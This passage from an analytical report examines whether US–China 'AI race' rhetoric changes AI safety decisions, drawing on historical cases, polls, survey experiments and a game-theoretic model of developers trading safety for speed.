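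Researchers could also examine how promoters respond to news. Sacks and OpenAI both treated DeepSeek's success as a reason for policies they already favored. A Chinese setback would be a better test, because promoters who sincerely fear losing should then feel less urgency and change their request. Those with other motives would probably find a new reason for the same request.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 potential American regulations. Businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, while governments, universities and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. The study did not examine race claims, but its method could show whether companies that invoke China offer evidence about it.

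Knowing why people use the race frame would help predict what would happen if the language disappeared, but it would not settle whether the race is real, because a self-interested person can be right. A sincere believer who stopped seeing a race would have less reason to oppose a safety rule, while a lobbyist could turn to other arguments. For example, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, already argued in its comment on the Action Plan that separate rules from every agency and all 50 states would confuse companies that build or use AI.

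## How can the effect of the words be told apart from the effect of the rivalry?

Race framing changed a safety decision if officials or executives would have decided differently had people described the same rivalry in other words. Nobody can rerun events to check. A researcher may find that a government talked constantly about a race and then loosened a safety rule, but at least three other explanations fit those facts:

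1. The rivalry caused both the talk and the decision. After a strong Chinese model comes out, officials might talk more about a race and also drop a rule that delays American models, even if nobody was listening to the talk.
2. The decision came first. Officials already wanted to drop the rule and found the race a convenient reason.
3. The talk made the rivalry worse, and the worsened rivalry led to the decision. The words then mattered, but only indirectly.

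Rivalry may cause both race talk and looser rules. To account for this, a researcher could compare periods when the rivalry was equally intense and see whether more race talk still went with looser rules. But if talk also intensifies the rivalry, holding the rivalry constant removes part of the effect the researcher wants to measure.

Pressure to cut corners also arises without any rival. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) describes the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft. Its developers were behind schedule, so they ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The program's manager blamed the rush on a funding deadline. If the Pentagon had been warning of an aircraft race at the time, investigators could easily have attributed the skipped tests to those warnings.

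Talk could worsen a rivalry through a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make other states less safe, so they respond in kind. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that race language can create such a dilemma where none existed, because each country invests in the belief that it is in a race and the other sees the investment as a sign of hostile intent.

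China's chip industry is a partial example. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher, testified to the House committee on competition with China that American export controls had pushed Chinese leaders to speed up plans to build nearly the whole chip supply chain at home. Chinese companies supplied 41 percent of China's AI chips in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had held at least 90 percent of that market before 2023. But export controls are actions, and Chinese leaders would have had good reason to respond to them even if no American official had ever called AI a race.

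### Is China racing?

The race between the United States and China can explain less about American decisions if it is partly fictional. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2018 Cambridge warning about race rhetoric, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of the two countries racing to dominate the world through AI began as a fiction and in important ways still is one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes the passage at length. Ó hÉigeartaigh reasons that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and he finds the stronger versions of the story almost only in the West. He says the race to AGI that does exist is mostly among American companies.

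In an article for The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, call some rivalry between the two countries over AI inevitable. But they report that most of China's influential policy advisers do not expect AGI soon, and that its top leaders have not made AGI a national target or started a huge state project to build it.

Chinese planning documents support them. The AI+ plan of August 2025 does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Even that may be a weaker commitment than it appears, because the Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and lacks some of the grander associations of "AGI". Transformer also found no concerted government effort to pool the country's computing power, which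 a state project on that scale would need.

The spending figures support this too. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest about $53 billion over three years, according to Chan, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Chan thinks Chinese companies and officials are running different races, to make models cheaper to run, to spread them through the economy and to build them into robots and other machines.

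Several of these sources are not independent of each other. Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the research that the Transformer article draws on. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which calls it "far from clear" that the two countries are racing, relies partly on his work. But anyone can check the plans and the spending. A bigger weakness is that a secret military program would not appear in a public plan.

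### The case that the race is real

The heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu AI have said they want to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's primary objective. These companies are also close behind their American rivals. In April 2026, Chan put the best Chinese models several months or more behind the best American ones, despite the export controls. DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model four months after OpenAI had shown, with o1, that such models worked. A passage published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes Chinese developers as "doggedly in pursuit" and predicts that they will follow closely if an American company reaches superintelligence.

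American officials say that some of this progress comes from copying. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that in September 2026 three American security agencies accused six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Arbel and Tokson report that Anthropic had earlier described campaigns by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax involving more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Chan considers the campaigns serious but thinks they cannot fully explain Chinese progress, because Chinese laboratories have also published real innovations.

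Distillation shows that Chinese companies want to catch up. It is weaker evidence of a race to superintelligence, because a company that only wanted to sell a good, cheap chatbot would have the same reason to copy. Distillation also makes winning less valuable. Arbel and Tokson argue that when knowledge leaks this quickly, a leader who speeds up also speeds up its competitors.

The Chinese state has shown interest too. Amadori and colleagues cite the Bank of China's announcement of one trillion yuan for AI and robotics, and reports that the authorities had warned leading AI figures against traveling to the United States. Chan writes that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for both attack and defense.

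The best public evidence on military thinking comes from *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study of 140 Chinese academic articles published between 1988 and 2022. The study includes every article in China's largest academic database with the words for "intelligent" and "military" in its title. The writers were mainly officers, defense engineers, policy analysts and academics. Ninety articles mentioned the United States, which came up more often than all other countries combined.

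The writers mostly described China as behind and wanted it to catch up, which contradicts the claim, common in Washington at the time, that China had already won. But a country trying to catch up is still competing. Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defence University wrote that with this technology, "Once we can't catch up, we may never catch up". This closely resembles the American fear that whoever gets ahead first will stay ahead, so the idea is not only Western.

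The articles also show the rivalry reinforcing itself. Chinese interest rose sharply in 2015 and 2016, after the Pentagon announced its "Third Offset" strategy for keeping a technological lead and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat a top human player at the board game Go. Several of the articles cite one of these events as a reason for urgency, which is better evidence of influence than timing alone. Like the chip controls, though, both were more than words, since the strategy came with research programs and AlphaGo was a working system.

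The sample is limited because people who write about military AI tend to believe in it, the database contains no secret documents, and the articles stop in 2022. The study also asserts that American stories about a race motivated the Biden administration's chip restrictions, but articles by Chinese strategists cannot show why American officials acted.

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. CEPA, a Washington think tank, warns that writers can select statistics to tell any story because so many are available and experts agree so little on which ones matter. Graylin argues in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the competition and its risks are real, but that the story of a decisive race to AGI is incomplete.

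China competes for markets, military capability and technical standing, and some of its companies aim for AGI, but there is little public evidence that its government is trying to reach superintelligence before the United States does. The rivalry could therefore explain an American decision about chip exports or military AI even if race language had no effect. It is a poorer explanation for a decision that officials made because they thought China was about to build superintelligence, since they would have been relying on someone's description of China or on intelligence that the public has not seen.

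### What strictly counts as an arms race

Scharre argues that even the military competition is not an arms race. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which requires two or more countries with roughly comparable power and closely linked foreign and defense policies. Their military spending must grow abnormally fast at the same time, because of the military rivalry itself and not domestic pressures. Wallace considered growth of 4 to 5 percent a year, after inflation, normal. In an arms race, it exceeds 10 percent and can reach 20 or 25 percent.

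The United States and China arguably meet the conditions about power and policy, but Scharre thinks they don't meet the one about spending. One estimate put the Pentagon's AI research and development at $5 billion in 2020, or about 0.7 percent of its budget. That figure is old, and it measures the size of the spending, whereas Wallace's test concerns its growth. Transformer's figures imply that the Pentagon's requests for AI funding grew by roughly 31 percent a year from 2021 to 2024. But Wallace meant military spending as a whole, and a small item can grow quickly without changing the total much.

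The condition about causes is harder to check, because anyone applying the definition has to work out whether the rivalry or domestic politics caused the spending. If contractors' lobbying drove up the Pentagon's AI budget, for example, the increase would not count toward an arms race in Wallace's sense, however large.

Race language could still be harmful even if Scharre's conclusion is correct. He thinks the two countries are in a security dilemma, and he repeats the warning from his 2019 article, *Killer Apps*, that the perception of a race is itself dangerous.

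### Process tracing

Process tracing tests a causal claim about a single case by comparing the record of events with what should appear there if each plausible explanation were true. Suppose an agency drops a rule that required safety tests. Race framing may have changed officials' minds, or new intelligence about China may have. Companies may have complained about costs, or the officials may have opposed the rule from the start. A researcher would look through drafts, emails, calendars and meeting notes for evidence that fits one explanation but not the others.

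If officials made the decision before anyone presented the race argument to them, the argument did not cause it. The choice of which rules to cut is also evidence, because an official who fears losing time would likely start with the rules that delay developers the most. The Action Plan also called for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from federal AI safety guidance, as Arbel and Tokson note. Deleting those references would save developers little time, so a political objection to the topics explains the change better than a race does.

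Researchers usually sort the evidence into four kinds of test, which the political scientist Stephen Van Evera named in the 1990s. The tests differ in how strongly an explanation predicts the evidence, and in how surprising the evidence would be if the explanation were false. The table applies them to the dropped rule. All the percentages are invented, including the starting probability of 50 percent that race framing made the difference.

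| Test and evidence | Chance of finding it if the frame mattered | Chance if it did not | Belief if found | Belief if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind: an official cites the race in public | 80% | 60% | 57% | 33% |
| Hoop: the official heard the race argument before deciding | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| Smoking gun: a private memo shows that the argument changed the official's mind | 30% | 3% | 91% | 42% |
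| Doubly decisive: complete minutes show the argument reversing the decision | 95% | 3% | 97% | 5% |

The last two columns come from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of an explanation after new evidence. If *F* means that the frame mattered and *E* is the evidence, then:

P(*F* given *E*) = P(*E* given *F*) × P(*F*) / [P(*E* given *F*) × P(*F*) + P(*E* given not *F*) × P(not *F*)]

For the public statement, this is (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.40 / 0.70, or 57 percent. For the memo, it is (0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 0.5) = 0.15 / 0.165, or 91 percent.

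The public statement is very weak evidence that the frame mattered. It was likely if the frame mattered, but nearly as likely if it did not, because officials who want to drop a rule for other reasons also say that America must beat China. The memo is much stronger evidence because it would be ten times as likely if the frame mattered as if it did not. The absence of a memo is only weak evidence that the frame did not matter, since most people who change their minds never write a memo about it.

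Officials in one administration share talking points, so statements from ten of them citing the race may be little better evidence than a statement from one. A researcher who mistakenly treated the ten statements as independent evidence would raise their belief from 50 to 95 percent.

A memo can cite competition with China without showing that race language affected the decision. Suppose an official writes, "China's new model is three months behind ours, so we can't accept the delay." The memo shows that the official cared about the competition, but a plain report on the Chinese model, with no race language, might have had the same effect. Better evidence would be an official who already knew the facts about China and changed course only after hearing someone describe them as a race that America had to win. Such cases are probably rare, and even fewer are likely to be on record.

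The result also depends on the invented numbers. If officials sometimes write flattering memos for the record, a misleading one might turn up 10 percent of the time instead of 3, and finding it would raise belief only to 75 percent. With the original figures, a skeptic who started at 10 percent belief would reach 53 percent. Writing the numbers down at least lets two people see exactly where they disagree.

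Researchers also have to check who said the words they quote. Amadori and colleagues attribute the *Axios* passage about officials' private focus on China to Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, but the reporters wrote it themselves. A named official's admission would be stronger evidence than a journalist's summary of what several unnamed people "basically said". Even such an admission would show only that the officials believed in a race, not whether rhetoric or intelligence had convinced them.

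### The missile gap

The "missile gap" of 1957 to 1961 shows how much the evidence can change once secret records become available. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, American politicians and journalists warned that it would soon have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. A secret National Intelligence Estimate from August 1958 gave the warning some support, judging that the Soviets could have about 500 by the early 1960s. Senator John F. Kennedy took up the warning that month and used it in his 1960 presidential campaign.

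President Eisenhower doubted that there was a missile gap, partly because of photographs from secret U-2 spy flights, but he could not publish them. In February 1961, Kennedy's new defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that the gap did not exist. That September, an intelligence estimate based partly on satellite photographs put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. Later research suggests that only about four were working.

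A careful researcher in 1960, with only public sources, could reasonably have concluded that politicians were talking about a missile race because the United States was losing one. Declassified records show that there was no missile gap, although the rivalry was real. They also show that the government's own analysts had predicted something similar, so the politicians who claimed there was a gap were not necessarily lying. The air force, which wanted more missiles, gave higher estimates than the army and navy, but the Soviet Union was so closed that analysts could easily have made honest mistakes.

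The records are less clear about whether the talk caused the American buildup. Kennedy asked Congress for faster missile programs in March 1961, a month after McNamara had dismissed the gap, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Belief in an existing gap therefore cannot explain the whole buildup. Kennedy may have felt bound by his campaign, or he may have wanted the missiles anyway. McNamara gave another reason in a 1967 speech. The Soviets could have built many more missiles, he said, and American planners had prepared for that possibility. He added that the United States would not have needed so many missiles if it had known what the Soviets planned. His account is plausible, but he was explaining his own decision six years later.

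AI will be harder to check than missiles were because, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out, nobody can count AI capabilities the way analysts count planes or missiles. Satellites can find a data center, and trade records can reveal some chip purchases, but neither shows how capable a model is or what its developers intend to do with it.

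## Do race messages and race conditions change what people want and do?

Experiments can separate the effect of race messages from the effect of the rivalry itself, which the historical record rarely does. If researchers choose at random who reads a message about an AI race and who doesn't, both groups face the same real rivalry, so a clear difference between their answers must come from the message. No published experiment appears to vary only the race wording. In the closest one, short messages about an arms race barely changed what Americans wanted. Polls suggest that most Americans want their country to lead in AI, but that many would still choose safety over speed. A mathematical model shows how competition itself could make developers take more risks, and an experiment with paired players gives weak support to this idea.

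### Three messages about an arms race

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, report a survey of 2,000 American adults from June 2018. They randomly divided the respondents into four groups of about 500, and three of the groups read a short message in the style of a news article:

- **Nationalism:** Military and technology leaders want the government to invest much more in AI to stay ahead of China. A leaked memo compares China's effort to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb.
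- **War risks:** Racing could lead both countries to deploy military AI that they can't control, with catastrophic accidents. Elon Musk warns of a third world war.
- **Common humanity:** The same warning about accidents, followed by Stephen Hawking's view that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization but could also do good if people manage it properly.

The fourth group, the control, read none of these. Everyone then rated two statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The second was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, for instance on common safety standards, even if it had to give up some advantages. The averages below come from the published answers and count each "don't know" as the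 overall average, as Zhang and Dafoe did.

| Group | Agreed with military investment | Average score, military investment | Average score, cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 49% | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Nationalism | 48% | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| War risks | 46% | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Common humanity | 50% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The only clear effect Zhang and Dafoe found was that the war-risks message reduced support for military investment. Their chapter *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports a 27 percent reduction but does not explain what the percentage refers to. It almost certainly refers to the average score, which fell 27 percent, from 0.61 in the control group to 0.45. The share who agreed fell by only three percentage points, so readers could easily misread the figure as a 27-point drop in support.

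That is a misleading way to describe a small change. The average moved by about 0.17 points on a scale from −2 to +2. If the same answers had been scored from 1 to 5, the average would have fallen from 3.61 to 3.45, or about 5 percent. The report's opening summary describes the result better, stating that the message "slightly decreases" support.

Even this small effect could be due to chance. By a rough calculation, its margin of error is about 0.14 points either way. The study also compared three messages with the control group on two statements each, and if the messages had no effect, the chance that at least one of these six comparisons would be statistically significant could be as high as one in four. The common-humanity message is another reason for doubt. It contained the same paragraph about catastrophic accidents and differed only in the quotation that followed, yet its readers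 supported military investment about as much as the control group did. Perhaps Musk's mention of a world war made the difference, but the warning about racing was evidently not enough by itself.

The nationalism message most resembles the race language of American officials. It did not increase support for military investment. Average support was slightly lower in the group that received it than in the control group, but the difference was well within the range of chance.

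### Everyone had already read about a race

These results provide little evidence about the effect of the race frame itself, because Zhang and Dafoe showed it to all 2,000 respondents. Before the groups read their separate messages, everyone read that "Leading analysts believe that an 'AI arms race' is beginning" between the United States and China. The two statements they rated also mentioned the arms race, and one mentioned falling behind China.

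The experiment therefore measures the effect of a second message on people who have just read a first one. If a single mention of an arms race is enough to change people's minds, it would have changed them in all four groups, and comparing the groups would not reveal it. The nationalism message may have failed because it added little to what its readers had just learned, or because race language does not affect the public much, and the data fit both explanations.

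A better experiment would vary the wording and the facts separately. With two versions of each, there would be four short texts:

| | Neutral wording | Race wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Small gap** | China's best AI models are three months behind America's | China is three months behind America in the race to dominate AI |
| **Large gap** | China's best AI models are two years behind America's | China is two years behind America in the race to dominate AI |

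Differences between the columns would show the effect of the words, and differences between the rows would show the effect of the information. Researchers could ask about a specific safety rule, such as mandatory testing before release, instead of military spending. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one from the war-risks message, they would need about 650 people per text. To detect an effect half that size, they would need about 2,600 per text.

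Longer texts may also have more effect than short ones. An American survey experiment from May 2024 compared people who read a mock news article of about 400 words with people who read only a definition of AI. An article on the dangers of AI lowered ratings of its likely effects on jobs, health care and other parts of life by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, and slightly raised support for federal regulation. An equally long article on the benefits raised the ratings by 0.4 points but did not reduce support for regulation. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, so the results describe fairly attentive readers. Neither article was about a race, but the second result is relevant to race messages because it suggests that making people more hopeful about a technology does not necessarily make them want fewer rules for it.

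No published experiment seems to have tested race wording on officials or executives, whose decisions matter most here. The wording could affect them less or more than it affects survey respondents. They know more about AI, so reading one paragraph is less likely to change their minds. But they have also heard the message many times, and an experiment that shows it to them once more can't measure the effect of that repetition.

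### Polls with a price and polls without one

Polls do not isolate the effect of a message either, but they show how much the answers depend on the question. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) and Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) both asked how important it is for the United States to lead, without mentioning any downside. Three other pollsters asked about a trade-off. The AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for more cautious AI development, shared its results with TIME. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports findings from the polling company Change Research. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarizes a *Politico* poll released during the September 2026 debate over a slowdown.

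| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025 | How important is US leadership in AI, from 0 to 10? | 72% answered 6 or higher |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | How important is it that the US leads in developing AI? | 43% extremely or very, 34% somewhat, 22% not too or not at all |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | A "careful controlled approach", or moving as fast as possible to be first? | 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred the careful approach |
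| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if China might take the lead? | A majority preferred stricter rules |
| *Politico*, September 2026 | Is it acceptable to slow down, and perhaps fall behind, to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity? | Split |

In the first two rows, support for American leadership is 72 percent in RAND's poll and 43 percent in Pew's, about a year later. Most of that gap comes from where the pollsters divided their scales. RAND's figure includes answers of 6 out of 10, which is just above the middle and so closer to "somewhat important" than to "very important". Pew's figure leaves out "somewhat" answers. Including them brings its total to 77 percent, slightly higher than RAND's.

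RAND interprets its result as a "resounding yes" to whether Americans see AI as a contest their country must win. But people can call a goal important without putting it above everything else, and RAND did not ask what they would give up for it. More usefully, RAND found that people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about Chinese leadership. RAND infers that the worry comes from people's general view of China. If so, messages about AI may have contributed little to that worry.

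Pew's results are also some evidence against the idea that fear of losing makes people want to race. Thirty-six percent of Americans thought China was ahead in AI, and 12 percent thought the United States was. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think China was ahead (43 percent against 30 percent), but less likely to think it very important for America to lead (34 percent against 54 percent). Women differed from men in the same way. These are group averages, so they don't show whether individuals who think China is ahead care more about leading. Still, they suggest that party and general outlook matter more to whether people want America to lead than beliefs about who is winning.

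Among the polls with a trade-off, the AI Policy Institute's wording probably helped the cautious side. It described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which would appeal to the people most worried about China. The alternative was to move "as fast as possible", an extreme position that few politicians defend in those words. The same poll asked how America should use its advantage in AI. Half of the voters wanted to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and tough testing requirements, while 23 percent wanted to build such systems as fast as possible and gain a decisive advantage over China. This cautious option depends on an American lead, so it might attract people who want to win.

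Change Research set a harder test, because its question told voters that strict rules might make America lose the lead. Even with this warning about China, most of the 2,702 registered voters preferred the rules. Republicans were less enthusiastic than Democrats, but more Republicans supported regulation than opposed it. The warning may have changed some minds, but to find out how many, Change Research would have had to ask a random half of the voters the same question without it.

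*Politico*'s respondents were more divided, even though 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. One likely reason is that slowing down is a bigger sacrifice than accepting stricter rules, since a country might adopt the rules and still stay ahead. Opinion could also have shifted in the five months between the polls.

### How people can want both the lead and the rules

A majority for American leadership and a majority for safety over speed do not contradict each other. Suppose that a voter scores four possible futures like this:

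| | America leads | China leads |
|---|---|---|
| **Strict safety rules** | 10 | 6 |
| **Weak safety rules** | 4 | 0 |

This voter values America leading in AI at four points, with or without strict rules, so she tells RAND that it is important. She values strict rules at six points, whoever leads. When a pollster makes her choose between strict rules with China ahead and weak rules with America ahead, she picks the strict rules, by six points to four. Her preferences stay the same throughout, and her answers differ because the pollsters gave her different choices.

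In a March 2025 Change Research survey of 2,299 voters, a majority wanted to keep America's lead in AI and slow China's progress, and a majority wanted stricter rules even if these made American companies less competitive. Two majorities of the same group must overlap, so at least some voters wanted both. Zhang and Dafoe's respondents did not see military investment and cooperation with China as opposites either. The correlation between the two answers was −0.05, so knowing a person's answer to one question barely helped predict the other.

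Telling this voter only that leadership in AI matters would not change her choice, because she already agrees. To change it, a race message would have to make a Chinese lead seem much worse to her, or strict rules much less useful. The pollster assumes in the question that strict rules would lose America the lead, but political disputes are often about whether they would.

People outside the United States also prefer safety. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. They asked each person to choose between pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in three ways: whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.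 Because these features varied independently, the researchers could measure each one's effect on people's choices.

Safety had by far the largest effect. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that favored innovation, which implies that they chose the former about 56 percent of the time and the latter about 44 percent. The preference for safety was among the strongest in the United States, weaker in India, and not statistically significant in China. Americans probably hear more about an AI race than most of the other nationalities in the survey, so race talk has evidently not turned them against safety. Their preference for safety could have been even stronger without race talk, but the countries differ in too many other ways to tell from this comparison.

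Lundgren and Tallberg also compared ordinary respondents with an elite group of people with high incomes, advanced education and managerial or professional jobs. The elite group preferred safety less strongly. Most senior officials and executives belong to that group, so polls of the general public may overstate how cautious officials and executives are. The study's proposals did not mention a race, so it can't show whether race language affects elites more than other people.

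### A model of cutting corners to win

*Racing to the precipice* presents a mathematical model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Only the winner's precautions affect the risk of disaster, because the other teams never finish.

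Suppose your team has a capability of 0.8. Your rival has a capability of 0.5 and a safety level of 0.4, which gives a score of 0.1. You win if your own score, 0.8 − *s*, is greater than 0.1, so you can win with a safety level *s* just under 0.7. The chance of disaster is then just over 30 percent.

Now suppose someone convinces you that your rival's capability is 0.7. You would expect your rival to score 0.3, so you would have to reduce your safety level to just under 0.5 to be sure of winning. The chance of disaster would rise to just over 50 percent. If the rival's capability is really 0.5, you have added 20 percentage points of risk to win a race you would have won anyway. The missile gap was a real case of overestimating a rival's strength.

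This example simplifies the model by holding the rival's safety level fixed. In the full model, both teams adjust their safety levels to each other's, and the levels they reach at equilibrium depend on enmity, *e*, which measures how much less a team values a rival's success than its own. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. At an enmity of 0, it doesn't care who wins, and at an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

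When the teams know each other's capabilities, the stronger one always wins, but it has to leave the weaker one with no reason to overtake it. Let the gap between their capabilities be Δ and the leader's safety level be *s*:

1. To overtake the leader, the weaker team would have to reduce its own safety level to just under *s* − Δ. Its project would then succeed with a probability of about *s* − Δ, which is also what overtaking is worth to it.
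2. If it lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the weaker team.
3. The leader is secure when overtaking is worth no more than losing. The highest safety level that achieves this satisfies *s* − Δ = *s*(1 − *e*), which gives *s* = Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ is larger than *e*.

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − Δ/*e*. The next table shows this chance for the true gap in the example (0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3) and for the mistaken gap (0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1).

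| Enmity | Chance of disaster, gap of 0.3 | Chance of disaster, gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 60% |

Race language could make a rival seem closer, which would move a team from the middle column of the table to the right-hand column. It could also increase enmity, which would move the team up the table. The paper includes neither mistaken beliefs nor language, so both effects are extensions of its argument. Increasing enmity is closer to what people usually mean by a framing effect, because enmity can grow without anyone learning anything new about the rival.

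The paper's formulas also show that accurate information about capabilities can add substantially to the danger. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities that could be anything from 0 to 1. If neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, the formulas give a 50 percent chance of disaster. If both teams know both capabilities, the average chance is 67 percent. Sometimes they learn that the gap is large and the leader can take more care, but more often they learn that it is small. At an enmity of 0.5, the figures are 0 percent and 42 percent. A calm, truthful briefing on a Chinese model might therefore reduce safety as much as a slogan about winning.

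The exact percentages mean little, because nobody can measure a real company's capability or enmity on these scales. The model also assumes that the first team to finish gains everything and that precautions always slow a team down. A company that expects to lose customers after an accident, or that finds faults more cheaply by testing early, has less reason to cut corners. The model does show that sensible developers who fully understand the danger could still choose to run a high risk of disaster.

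### A race game with real players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave under this kind of pressure. They recruited participants online and asked each pair to play two companies competing to develop a technology. Their main analysis covers 338 people.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an Unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and earned more in that round. After five rounds, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. The player in front at the end won a prize of 100 units, or half of it in a tie. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game, and the risk grew with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. A player who always chose Unsafe faced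 the maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

Each player has an incentive to choose Unsafe slightly more often than the other, but both do badly if they keep trying to get ahead. For example, in a nine-round game with a maximum risk of 90 percent, two players who always choose Safe tie and earn 59 units each. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins the whole prize with only a 10 percent risk of a setback, for an expected total of about 99 units. If both always choose Unsafe, they tie again but can expect only about 7 units each.

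The researchers preregistered two main predictions, recording them publicly before collecting the data. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected a person's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe play. Neither prediction held. People played Unsafe almost equally often at 60 and 90 percent. The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing the early results. Its players appear to have chosen Unsafe more often than the others, although a caption in the paper states the opposite.

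The findings about rivalry come from exploratory analyses, in which the researchers looked for patterns after the predictions had failed, so they are more likely to be due to chance. The strongest finding was that players tended to copy their rivals. If a player had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds that the player would choose Unsafe next by about 1.8. A player who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 65 percent of the time.

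Part of this apparent copying may come from pairs of two reckless players, whose Unsafe moves would look like replies to each other. In a second analysis that allows for such differences between pairs, the odds rise by a factor of only about 1.3, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Fernández Domingos and Han describe their results as associations, not as proof that one move caused the next.

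The evidence that falling behind leads to Unsafe play is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were about a third higher for each step they trailed. That result is barely statistically significant, and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out each player's first move. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival had chosen Safe, the pattern disappeared or reversed. In simpler analyses that average over all these situations, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, if anything, perhaps because Unsafe moves had put them ahead.

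The experiment could not test the effect of race language, because all the players received the same description of the game. Researchers could test this by keeping the rules the same and telling half the players that they were in a race and the other half that they were managing a development project. The experiment also could not test the effect of racing itself, because every player had a rival and a prize to win. Testing that would require a comparison group who developed the technology alone or earned nothing extra for finishing first.

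The setbacks also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt people who had no part in the decision. Players might be more careful if their choices could harm others, or less careful if others suffered most of the harm. The players were also not executives or officials with careers and companies at stake. About 44 percent came from South Africa, where the researchers happened to find the most participants.

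If people copy their rivals, the most influential part of a race message may be what it claims about the other side's behavior. An executive who hears that Chinese developers are skipping safety tests has a reason to skip some too, even if nobody mentions a race. But players were also more likely to switch to Safe after their rival had chosen it, so credible evidence that a competitor was testing its models carefully might encourage caution.

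## Has race framing changed AI safety rules?

Opponents of AI safety rules often argue that the rules would help China win, but no public record shows that this argument determined the outcome of any American rule. Other explanations fit most decisions about these rules at least as well. The best evidence that race framing influenced policy comes from the chip export controls of October 2022, where it supported more regulation.

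Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, makes the fullest case for the opposite view, that race framing has led governments to give up safety oversight because they believe this makes them more secure. Individual decisions are a good test of his claim because each has a date, a written text and known opponents.

### California's veto of SB 1047

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have made developers run safety tests on models costing more than $100 million to train and created a state board to oversee those models. Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, reported that the bill could have become a national standard in practice because no federal law existed, and that the technology industry lobbied hard against it. The campaign included the Andreessen Horowitz website that warned of China taking the lead. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the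 bill on September 29, 2024.

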